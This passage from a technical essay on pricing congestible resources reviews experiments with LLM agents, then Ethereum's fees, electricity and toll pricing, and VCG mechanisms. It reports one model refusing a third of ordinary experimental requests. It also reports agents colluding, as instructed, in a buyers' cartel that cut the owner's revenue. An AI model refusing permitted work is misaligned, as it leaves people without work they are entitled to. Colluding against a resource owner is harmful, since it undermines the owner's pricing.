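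Johnson also reports that some agents profit while the system fails. With a capacity of one, these agents won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 92%. But an agent can win an overloaded round only by staying away, so they did not use the resource in most of the rounds they won.

A companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), tested commercial models in groups of three or four, again without a price. These agents knew the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Agents that decided by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

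Coin flips are a demanding benchmark for self-interested agents, because the scoring penalises an agent that stays away when there is room. In the equilibrium where all four agents request with the same probability, each requests about 65% of the time, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore performed close to this selfish equilibrium, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Even that difference is uncertain, because the 43 runs also varied in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness.

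The personality instructions had a large effect on overload, even though the payoffs stayed the same. With three agents and a capacity of one, the overload rate was 25% when all the agents were told to be cautious and 89% when all were told to be optimistic. The pricing theorem holds for noisy payoff estimates only if the errors average to zero, but an instruction to be optimistic pushes every agent's estimate in the same direction.

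### A warning that fills one road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents a daily choice between two identical roads without tolls. Travel on each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of agents on it, so every trip took 60 minutes when the agents split evenly. All the agents used GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning. Each agent saw its own last five trips and, in three of the four conditions, a daily broadcast. One version of the broadcast warned that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to the recommended road.

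| Daily broadcast | Agents taking the road that was less crowded the day before | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Travel times of both roads | 69% | 71 minutes |
| Name of the less crowded road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| Name of the less crowded road, plus the warning | 4% | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, much like the two-round cycles of learners that take large steps. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road until the experiment ended at round 100, in all ten runs. When 47 agents were on the crowded road, any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Their regret grew by more than an hour per day without slowing down, so these agents do not meet the no-regret standard.

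The experiment also included simulated drivers that followed a logit learning rule. Publishing both travel times made these drivers swing more, but it made the GPT agents swing less. A planner who simulated only standard learners would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether to publish the data.

The warning's effect depended on the model. It added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes.

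People did much better. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning, because some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it. In 24 mixed groups, all given the warning, people learned to use the road the agents avoided.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average time | Agents' average time | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
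| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

With 15 agents on one road, the load would be uneven even if all five people took the other road. The agents' owners would face most of the resulting congestion, so they have a reason to want better agents.

All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other. Still, the result is relevant to the pricing theorem's most basic assumption, that a higher price pushes agents away from a resource. If agents expected a high price to make everyone else leave, some might move towards the expensive resource, keeping the load high and the price rising. A large enough charge might eventually drive them away, but a possible saving of 69 minutes a day was not enough to do so.

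### Spare capacity that agents leave unused

Agents can also waste capacity when their information is correct and nobody warns them about the other agents. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, 16 agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and could use either of two servers at no charge. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. In a test where both servers were working and GPT-6 Luna agents saw the previous round's request counts, all 16 chose A. The ten whose requests failed then moved to B, and the eight still waiting after that moved back to A.

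In the main test, server A had just recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. Nine jobs remained with one round to go, and the servers could finish at most eight. The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request at A. Four of the five models then sent almost every request to A, which completed about six jobs while B sat idle. An agent that chose B instead would certainly have finished its job. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

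If every agent independently chose A with 74% probability, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average, the most possible without different roles. Ezaki and colleagues tried to create variety by adding a random number to each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
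|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Each number appeared with the same frequency in both of the last two columns, so the gains for Sol and Gemini came from giving different numbers to agents in the same group. Claude Opus 5.5, the fifth model, refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

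These tests cover two servers and a single final decision, so a price has no time to adjust. Behaviour also varied under the same prompt, with the share of Luna agents that chose A without seeing the success record ranging from 27% to 52% across separate rounds of testing. If a resource sets its price step based on how agents responded in the past, that step could therefore be wrong for how they respond later.

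### A reserve that runs down

In the pricing theorems, an agent's payoff depends only on the current round's choices and prices, but for some resources, past use also affects how much is available later. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four households that drew on a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. The reserve could hold 60 kilowatt-hours and refilled fastest when half full. Each household was an agent instructed to maintain its own electricity service. The agents knew that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but they paid nothing for what they drew.

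The four agents in each run used the same model, either GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round from the reserve. When the reserve could recharge by at least that much each round, the agents kept it close to or above half full. When it could recharge by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. At least 93% of the backup power they then needed was used in the second half of the run.

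The households could have prevented this by using 1.83 kilowatt-hours less per round, roughly 5% of their night-time demand. A capacity price with the capacity set at 9.17 would have risen until they made this cut, if the agents responded to it. More reasoning greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but didn't help GPT or Grok, so it was not a reliable substitute for the price.

Self-interest alone does not explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's, but would drain it at 90%. The agents behaved more like the less patient households. This similarity does not show how the agents weighed the future, because the calculation assumes an unlimited number of rounds and simple fixed policies. The experiment also used only one set of instructions.

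### Agents that face a price

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Gemini Pro agents paying a price that depends on everyone's choices. They used the proportional-share mechanism, where agents receive capacity in proportion to their payments. In their two-agent example, the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent. In the selfish equilibrium, each agent pays 0.5 and gets half the resource, for a net gain of 0.5.

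The outcome depended largely on the agents' instructions. When told to maximise their gain in the current round only, the agents reached the selfish equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over several rounds, they changed their payments very slowly. When the instructions didn't mention the number of rounds, their behaviour became unstable.

The agents cooperated to keep payments low when their instructions explained how. The instructions said that lowering all payments by the same factor would leave the shares unchanged and save everyone money. They also advised agents to signal cooperation with a low payment, match an opponent that did the same, and punish one that didn't. In one run, an agent cut its payment to 0.1 and kept it there after the other had paid 0.2, reasoning that both would gain 0.9 if the other matched it.

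Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum because they count only what the agents gain. The owner's revenue would fall from 1 to 0.2, while the division of the resource would stay the same. In effect, the agents formed a buyers' cartel, which violates the assumption that they treat the price as given. The instructions described the strategy, so the experiment shows that these agents can carry out such a scheme but doesn't show whether they would invent one.

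The second game resembles a congestion charge more closely, because the price per unit equals the agents' total use. Two agents that each valued a unit at 15 started at the selfish equilibrium of 5 units each. Within five rounds they cut their use to 3.75 units each, which raised each agent's net gain from 25 to 28.1. If the price represents delay, this cut removes wasteful overuse. If the price is a payment to an owner with spare capacity, the agents give up a quarter of their previous use only to pay less. The agents retaliated when the researchers made an opponent use more, and cooperation broke down near the end of the game.

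Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation to fairness, because the agents' written reasoning often assumed that others had the same values and should get similar results. Their formula for this has one weight for the other agents' gains and another for keeping everyone's use similar. A single choice cannot determine both weights, so the formula is more a description of the behaviour than an explanation. Cooperation stopped when the agents valued the resource very differently.

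When there were more than two agents, they cooperated only if they could see each agent's actions. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total is enough to calculate the best response. Users who see only a resource's price and load may therefore find it harder to collude, but they may also respond less predictably. The published cooperative runs of the first game are three trials of ten rounds, too few to show how often either happens.

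Other studies that include charges give only indirect evidence. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), simulated travellers choose between a free road and two toll roads, but the tolls do not depend on traffic. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) adds a tax on social costs to a model of farming and fishing households. A tax covering a quarter of those costs preserved a mixed economy, while instructions to be altruistic did not. This result supports changing payoffs instead of relying on instructions, but it describes the equilibrium of a simulated game, not how agents respond to a changing price.

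### Fitting a price to these agents

The pricing theorem allows all agents to have the same payoffs and learning rule, so sharing a model doesn't by itself violate its assumptions. The danger is that agents sharing a model may all switch options at the same price difference. Suppose all nine agents in the server experiment would leave A as soon as its price exceeded B's by more than 1. If they all saw the same prices, they would all choose the same server.

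Quoting agents slightly different prices could spread them out. If each agent's price gap included an independent random error between −0.5 and 0.5, a true gap of 0.72 would send seven of the nine agents to A on average. Each agent would have to pay the price it was quoted, or it would have no reason to act on that price. The random numbers helped two of the models. In the road experiment, giving the warning to only 5 of 20 agents cut travel time from 71 to 65 minutes. Neither test involved random prices, so it is unclear whether varying the prices would work with real charges.

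How a price is presented may matter as much as its size. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed agents on a circle and let them move after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents gathered when the description was a numerical summary but not when it was a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse in one of the two main settings. An operator that changed its price display from a number to a chart might therefore need to retest the agents' response, even if the pricing formula stayed the same.

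The agents may also take much larger steps than the theory allows. If costs are measured in hours, a one-hour cost difference would change a Hedge agent's probability of choosing a road by at most about half a percentage point with the agent step of about 0.022 that Tampubolon and Boche simulated. In the road experiment without a broadcast, 99% of the GPT agents switched every day. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) found similar overreactions among 40 simulated commuters who chose when to leave home. The commuters made large changes to their departure times after delays unless the researchers added a module that made them more reluctant to change.

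A developer could let the language model judge what a job is worth and leave the choice of resource to ordinary code that runs Hedge. This would restore the small steps that the theorem needs, but a resource has no mechanism to make its users' developers adopt the design. Mori and Johnson recommend a similar combination of model reasoning and randomised choices.

### Charges for tokens and computing

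AI agents already pay for a congestible resource when they use language models. Providers usually charge per token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. The paper treats congestion among users as an externality. A flat price per token discourages use overall, but it doesn't rise when servers are overloaded, so it gives agents no reason to wait for a quieter time.

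Some designs charge more for speed. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, calculate that a seller with a fast and a slow tier could earn 26–66% more than with the best single tier. Users choose a tier based on how much they value time, and the price within each tier does not depend on how much a user buys. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, let users bid for faster service when demand exceeds capacity. A program can adjust a user's bids over time to stay within a budget.

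*Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a working system at Google in which the price of the chips that teams use to train models changes with demand. Teams pay in an internal currency, and an automated bidder turns each team's balance, income and priorities into a bid. The bidder follows a fixed procedure, so the system does not test how language-model agents respond to prices.

The pricing theorem requires agents to know how much of the resource each option will use, but agents charged per token may not know this. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that leading models have difficulty predicting their own token use before they start a programming task. At $2 per million tokens, a job that might take one to four million tokens could cost $2 to $8. An agent could learn averages from past bills, but these help only if the next task resembles the earlier ones.

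## Reactive prices in blockchains, power grids and roads

The closest match to a capacity price in everyday use is the base fee of Ethereum, a public blockchain where people trade assets and run programs. Power companies and road authorities have also tried prices that follow load, usually with more central control, and the results have been mixed. On two Minnesota freeways, for example, more drivers entered the toll lanes when the price went up.

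### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum is maintained by a network of computers called nodes, one of which adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Every node has to process these transactions, so a block can't contain more work than ordinary nodes can handle. Ethereum measures this work in units called gas, and a simple transfer takes 21,000 gas.

Before August 2021, each user named a price per unit of gas and had to guess what others would offer. An upgrade called EIP-1559 replaced most of the guesswork with a base fee, which is the same for every transaction in a block. After each block, the nodes recalculate it:

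new fee = old fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target) / target)

This is close to the percentage form of the capacity price, with the target in place of capacity. A block can hold at most twice the target, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by the same percentage (Roughgarden, 2020, *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*).

In 2026, Ethereum's target is 30 million gas per block and its limit is 60 million (Wu and Leonardos, 2026, *More Meters or More Prices?*). The median fee from February to May was 0.107 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency). A block that used 45 million gas would be 50% over target, so the next block's fee would rise by 1/16, to 0.114 gwei. Six full blocks in a row, which take 72 seconds, would double the fee.

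Blocks can exceed their target size up to a fixed limit, which absorbs short bursts of demand. Buterin (2021) describes the aim in *EIP 1559 FAQ* as turning some of the volatility in fees into volatility in block size.

The learners here are users and the wallet software that helps them choose a bid. Each transaction includes the most its sender will pay and a small tip for whoever produces the block. The base fee depends only on gas used, not on these bids, although tips can determine which transactions get in when a block is full. No authority sets the fee from day to day, but people still have to agree on the rule for setting it. Developers propose the rule, and node operators adopt it by running compatible software and also set the gas limit.

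The protocol destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the block producer. This removes the profit motive that led owners in the earlier examples to overcharge. If producers kept the fee, they and users could gain by colluding against the protocol.

### How well use has followed the target

In *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) measured average use at 2.9% above the target in the first year or so. The figure barely changed while the base fee fell from about 100 gwei in January 2022 to about 10 gwei that August. It dropped to 2.0% after Ethereum changed its method of producing blocks. Wu and Leonardos's gas totals for February to May 2026 work out to 30.36 million per block, 1.2% above the target.

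Individual blocks vary much more. Ambrosia and Mizrach (2026) found in *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* that between 37.7% and 48.5% of blocks exceeded the target on any given day from January 2024 to March 2026. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* that transactions spent less time waiting to enter a block after the base fee began.

Ethereum increased its capacity three times in 2025 by raising its gas limit. To show how the price responded, the table compares the five weeks before and after each increase, using percentages calculated from Wu and Leonardos's data.

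| Change in gas limit | Increase in capacity | Change in base fee | Change in gas used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 36 million, February | 20% | −88% | +20% |
| 36 to 45 million, July | 25% | −59% | +25% |
| 45 to 60 million, November | 33% | −71% | +34% |

Use grew almost exactly in line with capacity each time, but the fee had to fall very far to attract the extra use. Wu and Leonardos infer that a 1% lower fee raised gas use by only 0.09% in the first case and 0.25% in the second. They exclude the November increase from their estimates because capacity for another kind of data also increased soon afterward.

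The gap between the two estimates shows how hard it is to measure demand when the price adjusts to keep use at a target. If interest in Ethereum fell just after a capacity increase, the fee would drop further while use stayed at the target, and users would seem less responsive to price than they are. Over a longer period, the median transaction fee fell from $3.79 in early 2024 to about 1.2 cents in early 2026, as the gas limit doubled and rollups, which handle transactions outside the main chain, got a cheaper way to post their data.

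### Why the average holds when the fee swings

Leonardos and colleagues proved that average use stays close to the target even if the fee never settles. Under an exact exponential rule, the logarithm of the fee is a running total of the deviations from the target, much as the capacity price is a running total of overload. Blocks empty at very high fees and fill at very low ones, which keeps the fee within bounds, so the average deviation shrinks towards zero.

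Ethereum's rule is a straight-line approximation to the exponential one, so average block use slightly exceeds the target. A full block followed by an empty one averages out to the target but multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875 = 0.984, and this 1.6% drop attracts more transactions. If every block were either full or empty, 53.1% of them would have to be full to keep the fee level. Average use would then be 6.3% above the target, which Leonardos and colleagues proved is the worst possible long-run result.

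For blocks of mixed sizes, the overshoot is roughly one sixteenth of the average squared deviation from the target, with deviations measured as a fraction of the target. An overshoot of 2.0% therefore means that blocks typically miss the target by 57%, and an overshoot of 1.2% means that they typically miss it by 44%. Random changes in demand produce the same overshoot as chaotic fees, so the overshoot alone is not evidence of chaos.

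*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) found that the fee can settle or become chaotic, depending largely on the size of the adjustment. In a later simulation by Leonardos and colleagues, users' valuations differed by only a few percent. The fee settled when the adjustment was below about 0.08, alternated between two levels from 0.1 to 0.3, and was mostly chaotic above that. Ethereum uses an adjustment of 0.125. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (2021) observed runs of blocks on the real network that alternated between full and empty.

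It is less clear that chaos causes such runs in normal conditions. Suppose a 1% higher fee reduces the next block's demand by ε%. Each block then multiplies a small error in the fee by 1 − ε/8, so swings grow only if ε exceeds 16. Demand can respond this strongly when many users' valuations are close together, because a small rise in the fee prices them out at once. The estimates of Wu and Leonardos are far below 1, but they describe changes over weeks. Users may respond much more strongly from one block to the next because they can wait a minute for a lower fee.

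### A fee that fell to its floor

Since March 2024, Ethereum has had a separate fee for data. Its buyers are the rollups, which post compressed records of their transactions to Ethereum in packages called blobs. Each blob holds 128 kibibytes. The protocol keeps a backlog of past use above the target and calculates the fee from it:

new backlog = max(0, old backlog + blobs used − target)

fee = minimum fee × exp(backlog / constant)

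The backlog is a capacity price without a leak, and the fee is an exponential function of it. *Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (Ghasemlu, 2026) checked all 6.65 million blocks up to late September 2026 and found that every update followed the published rules.

| Period | Target, blobs per block | Average use | Use as a share of target | Blocks at the minimum fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to May 2025 | 3 | 2.53 | 84% | 24.8% |
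| May to December 2025 | 6 | 4.56 | 76% | 48.9% |
| 3 to 9 December 2025 | 6 | 5.09 | 85% | 0% |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 10 | 4.66 | 47% | 0% |
| January to September 2026 | 14 | 4.20 | 30% | 0% |

The fee worked as intended when capacity was scarce. From October 2024 to May 2025, use averaged 97% of the target, while the fee varied widely from day to day. Rollups paid $10.4 million in the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

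In May 2025 the target doubled and the average cost of a blob fell from $1.40 to almost nothing. Purchases rose by 24%, with a statistical range of 8% to 40% according to Ghasemlu. This may overstate the effect of the price, because ether rose 22% in value the next day, which may itself have increased activity. Demand that responds this weakly to price rarely causes all agents to leave an expensive resource together, but it also means that the price must move a long way to correct even a modest overload.

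Once a blob fee has fallen to its minimum, it takes time to rise enough to affect demand. The minimum was 1 wei per unit, a billionth of a gwei. With the original target of three blobs per block and limit of six, the fee would take 38 minutes of completely full blocks to rise from the minimum to its average level in April 2025. With four blobs per block, it would take almost two hours. *EIP-7918 in Fusaka* explains that rollups barely notice a thousandfold increase from 1 wei, because they also pay the ordinary base fee for the transaction that carries the blob. While the fee is rising, rollups may want more space than a block can hold.

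Ethereum has therefore used a reserve price since December 2025. When the blob fee is below about one sixteenth of the base fee, the backlog cannot fall and rises with each blob, so the minimum blob fee moves with the cost of the rest of the transaction.

The new minimum has been the main influence on the blob fee in 2026, because capacity has grown much faster than demand. It governed 87% of updates between January and September. Ghasemlu estimates that this reserve price caused little lost value, at most $8,039 over 296 days, because few purchases depended on the price.

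### Learning agents in a simulated blob market

In *Do Rollups Self-Organize?*, Brini (2026) tested this rule with five simulated rollups that learned independently. Each saw its own queue and the current prices, and chose how many blobs to post in each block. The rollups learned by proximal policy optimisation, as did the toll-setting owners in Koohy and colleagues' work. The target was three blobs per block, and the agents settled at 3.32.

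Almost all of the excess comes from the test's design. The fee restarted at 1 wei every 2,000 blocks and had to climb to more than 10 billion wei. That climb takes about 0.3 extra blobs per block on average. Once a fee has reached a stable range, the rule forces average use towards the target, whoever the agents are.

This still required the agents to respond to the price. Simulated rollups that emptied their queues in every block posted 5.00 blobs on average and drove the fee to the simulation's ceiling. Rollups that posted only full blobs averaged 0.63. A fixed rule that compared the cost of waiting with the current price reached 3.29 and had lower costs than the learners, but it required knowing those costs in advance.

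Brini had to multiply demand by 100 to create scarcity, because the five rollups' actual demand left the fee at its floor. At 500 times actual demand, use rose to 4.29 blobs and the fee approached its ceiling. The simulation therefore supports the rule under moderate scarcity, but provides little evidence about the slack market of 2026.

### Fees with two speeds, and fees for several resources

Other blockchains use variants of the same rule. A price that adjusts quickly protects nodes from short bursts, while one that adjusts slowly can limit the growth of stored data over a month. *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026) studies a version on Robinhood Chain that combines both. In its example, the short-term target is 60 million gas per second and the long-term target is 10 million.

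If use runs at the limit of 192 million gas per second, the price rises by 20% every second. Steady use of 11 million gas per second, just above the long-term target, raises the price by about 10% a day, to about 20 times its starting level after 30 days.

Berger and colleagues calculate the cheapest way to exceed a desired average over a given period, then set the price so that even this would cost more than anyone could plausibly spend. With a single target, the cheapest strategy is usually to use nothing until the fee falls to its minimum, then hold use exactly at the target for as long as possible, and fill every block at the end. The final burst is relatively cheap because the price has not had time to rise. The calculation does not estimate how users respond to prices, whereas the overload guarantee for learning agents depends on agents responding in a particular way.

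Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will raise the gas limit to 200 million and count permanent storage separately from other gas. A single base fee will still apply to both, rising if either count exceeds the target and falling only if both are below it. A test network will activate the upgrade on 15 December 2026, but developers have not set a date for the main network (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*).

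Wu and Leonardos simulated growing capacity and found that storage reached its target first, which drove up the shared fee and left computation underused. A proposed system with separate fees for computation, data and storage achieved 4–34% more computation at similarly low congestion. The resources would still be partly coupled, because computation also produces data that must travel with the block. The forecast relies on the untested assumption that demand for each resource responds only to its own price. Ethereum has never changed the three prices separately, so past data cannot show whether users would switch between resources.

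### Five-minute electricity prices

A trial that began in 2006 on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State used prices to keep local power lines within their limits. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects; Part I. Olympic Peninsula Project* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that connected household water heaters and thermostats, commercial heating and cooling, municipal water pumps and several small generators. The system set a new price every five minutes, which shifted use away from congested periods, and the researchers concluded that price was an effective way to manage congestion.

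Electricity Forum's *PNNL project gives consumers a say in saving energy* reports that the year-long test included 112 homes and that customers could save about 10% on their bills. Homeowners could override the equipment, turn up the heat and pay the higher price. Such a small trial cannot show how a whole region would respond, particularly if nearly every home had the same equipment.

The price depended on bids as well as load. Greentech Media's *Results From the World’s Biggest Transactive Energy Test* describes the method as a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit bids and a program finds a price that balances them. Suppose a power line has 8 kilowatts to spare and four water heaters need 4 kilowatts each. They bid 30, 20, 12 and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At any price between 12 and 20 cents, two heaters run.

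An auction like this can prevent an overload, whereas a capacity price can respond only after one occurs, but it requires the equipment to report how much power it wants and what it would pay. The trial left decisions about comfort with the households but had a central marketplace, so it was less decentralised than Ethereum's base fee. Learning was also limited, because customers could learn which settings suited them but their equipment handled the bidding.

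### When real-time pricing makes the grid unstable

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analysed what happens when retailers pass wholesale prices straight on to customers. Demand and the wholesale price then affect each other in a feedback loop. They showed that this loop becomes more volatile as customers' responsiveness to price grows relative to producers', and can eventually become unstable.

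As a simplified example, suppose the price in each period equals the previous period's cost of producing the last unit used, and 1% more demand raises this cost by 2%. If customers cut their use by 0.4% for every 1% increase in price, a demand error of 10% becomes −8%, then 6.4%, then −5.1%, and dies out. If they cut it by 0.6%, the error grows instead, to −12%, then 14.4%, then −17.3%.

Automation could make this problem worse, because a thermostat or battery can respond to every five-minute change in the price of electricity, while most people don't check that often. Averaging each old price with the latest production cost would help, as it did in the earlier example with two resources. In the second case, averaging would turn an error of 10% into −1% after one round. But the right amount of smoothing depends on how responsive customers are, which changes as they install new equipment.

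Car chargers can create a peak even when the price is fixed in advance. Suppose the street cable has room for nine cars to charge at once, and twelve cars arrive half an hour apart, each needing two hours of charging. If they start on arrival, at most four charge at once, for a load of 44 kilowatts. If electricity becomes cheaper at midnight and every charger is set to start then, all twelve cars charge at once and overload the cable.

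The low electricity rate may reflect plenty of spare power in the region, but it does not reflect how much spare capacity the street's cable has. A separate price for the cable would help only if the chargers did not all stop and restart at the same price. Random delays would spread them out, as staggered updates do.

### Wholesale prices in Texas

In February 2021, a winter storm knocked out power plants in Texas while households needed more electricity for heating. The state's wholesale price stayed at or near its legal maximum of $9 per kilowatt-hour for several days. Most households had fixed rates, but customers of the retailer Griddy paid the wholesale price plus a monthly fee, and some of them received bills for thousands of dollars.

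A home using 40 kilowatt-hours a day would have paid $360 at the maximum price, compared with about $5 at an ordinary rate of 12 cents. The high price could not restore the missing supply quickly. It also could not reduce demand much, because few households faced it and those that did still needed heat. The grid operator had to cut power to millions of people.

The price was partly the result of an order from the state's utility regulator that wholesale prices reflect the power cuts, which kept them at the maximum. Later that year, Texas lawmakers banned wholesale-price plans for households. A household can learn from ordinary price changes to run its dishwasher when power is cheaper, but those changes give it little practice for an emergency. A cap on each customer's bill would limit the harm without changing the price that large, flexible users see.

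### Tolls that change every three minutes

Minnesota's express lanes come closer to a capacity price, because their tolls depend on how crowded the lanes are. The lanes were originally reserved for vehicles with more than one occupant. *MnPASS Modeling and Pricing Algorithm Enhancement* (Hourdos, Janson and colleagues, 2015) reports that a 2001 study found them underused on average, carrying fewer people than the ordinary lanes beside them even with more people in each vehicle. In 2003, the state legislature allowed solo drivers to pay to use the lanes on Interstate 394.

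The toll lanes opened on that freeway in 2005 and on Interstate 35W in 2009. Every three minutes, the system measures vehicle density in the lanes and adjusts the toll for solo drivers. A higher toll is supposed to keep enough of them out to maintain the lanes' speed.

Janson and Levinson (2014) found the opposite response when they analysed two years of toll and traffic data and ran three field experiments with changed prices. More solo drivers paid to enter when the toll was higher, but their number rose by a smaller percentage than the toll did. If it rose by half the percentage, for example, raising the toll from $2 to $3 would bring in about 25% more paying drivers.

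Ordinary data are misleading because crowded lanes cause high tolls, so high tolls and heavy use would appear together even if each increase kept some drivers away. Mobility Lab explains that in the experiments, the researchers changed the relationship between traffic and tolls without telling drivers. They could then compare how drivers responded to different tolls in similar traffic.

The likely explanation is that drivers took a high toll as a sign that the ordinary lanes were congested and the express lane would save more time. At the entrance, they could see the price but not the traffic several miles ahead. The Star Tribune's *Study* (2013) reported that drivers were paying $1 to $2 for each minute they saved, or more than $60 an hour. Some may have overestimated the time saved, though they may also have been paying for a more predictable trip.

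This response reverses the feedback that a capacity price relies on. Crowding raises the toll, the higher toll attracts more drivers, and the lane becomes more crowded. Later modelling suggests that this happens mainly at lower tolls, and that the cost outweighs the signal as the toll rises. If so, a toll could still control traffic, but it would first have to rise through a range where each increase makes congestion worse. If the maximum toll is within that range, the price cannot protect the lane from congestion.

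If the operator displayed current travel times for both sets of lanes, drivers would learn less from the toll. The operator could also base the toll partly on congestion in the ordinary lanes, so that it better reflected the time a driver would save. Either change could affect drivers' behaviour in other ways, so the operator would have to measure their response again. The same risk applies to software agents that treat a price as evidence of what others are doing, as language-model agents treated the traffic warning in the previous section.

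The drivers learn from repeated trips, and nobody asks them how much they value their time. Each toll depends only on local measurements, so daily operation is fairly decentralised. But a state agency owns the lanes, chooses the formula and can change it at will.

New York's charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan follows a published schedule rather than current traffic, with higher rates during the day than at night. Drivers know the price before they leave home and can choose another time or take the train. They also have no reason to treat the charge as information about that day's traffic. However, the schedule cannot respond to a crash or an unexpected crowd, and officials have to decide whether to revise it after seeing how traffic has changed.

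## Central allocation and allocation by stated preferences

A central planner can avoid the overload that builds up while a price is adjusting. On the two-user link, a planner who knows both utilities can assign 3 units to the first user and 7 to the second in the first round. A planner who doesn't know them can split the link equally or ask the users what they want. The table compares these options with the capacity price.

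| Scheme | Shares | Total utility | First user pays | Second user pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 and 5 | 32.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner who knows the utilities | 3 and 7 | 33.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism | 3 and 7 | 33.83 | 4.99 | 7.22 |
| Capacity price, once settled | 3 and 7 | 33.83 | 6.00 | 14.00 |

Equal shares do fairly well here because both users benefit from any amount. They fail in the earlier example where each user needs exactly 6 units, since 5 units are useless to both.

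### Why honest reports pay

If capacity were free, users would exaggerate how much they value it. The first user could claim a utility of 14 ln x, the same as the second user's, and get 5 units instead of 3. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes this incentive by charging each agent for the utility that others lose because of its presence. Ausubel and Milgrom describe the general procedure in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*.

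1. Every agent reports its utility for every share it might receive.
2. The planner chooses the allocation with the highest total reported utility.
3. For each agent, the planner calculates how much utility the others would have had without it, and subtracts what they have now. The agent pays the difference.

Without the first user, the second would have the whole link, worth 14 ln 10 = 32.24. It actually gets 7 units, worth 27.24, so the first user pays 4.99. In the same way, the second user pays 6 ln 10 − 6 ln 3 = 7.22.

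An agent's report cannot change the utility the others would have had without it. The agent's utility minus its payment therefore equals its true utility plus the others' reported utility, minus a constant. If the agent reports truthfully, the planner maximises this sum, so no other report can do better. This is true whatever the others report, so agents don't have to study each other.

For example, the second user ends up with 20.02 after payment if it reports honestly. If it claims only 10 ln x, it gets 6.25 units and pays 5.88. If it claims 20 ln x, it gets 7.69 units and pays 8.80. Either false claim leaves it with 19.77 after payment.

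Ausubel and Milgrom also prove that, when agents may have a wide enough range of utilities, these are the only payments under which reporting truthfully is always best for an agent, the allocation is always efficient, and agents that get nothing pay nothing.

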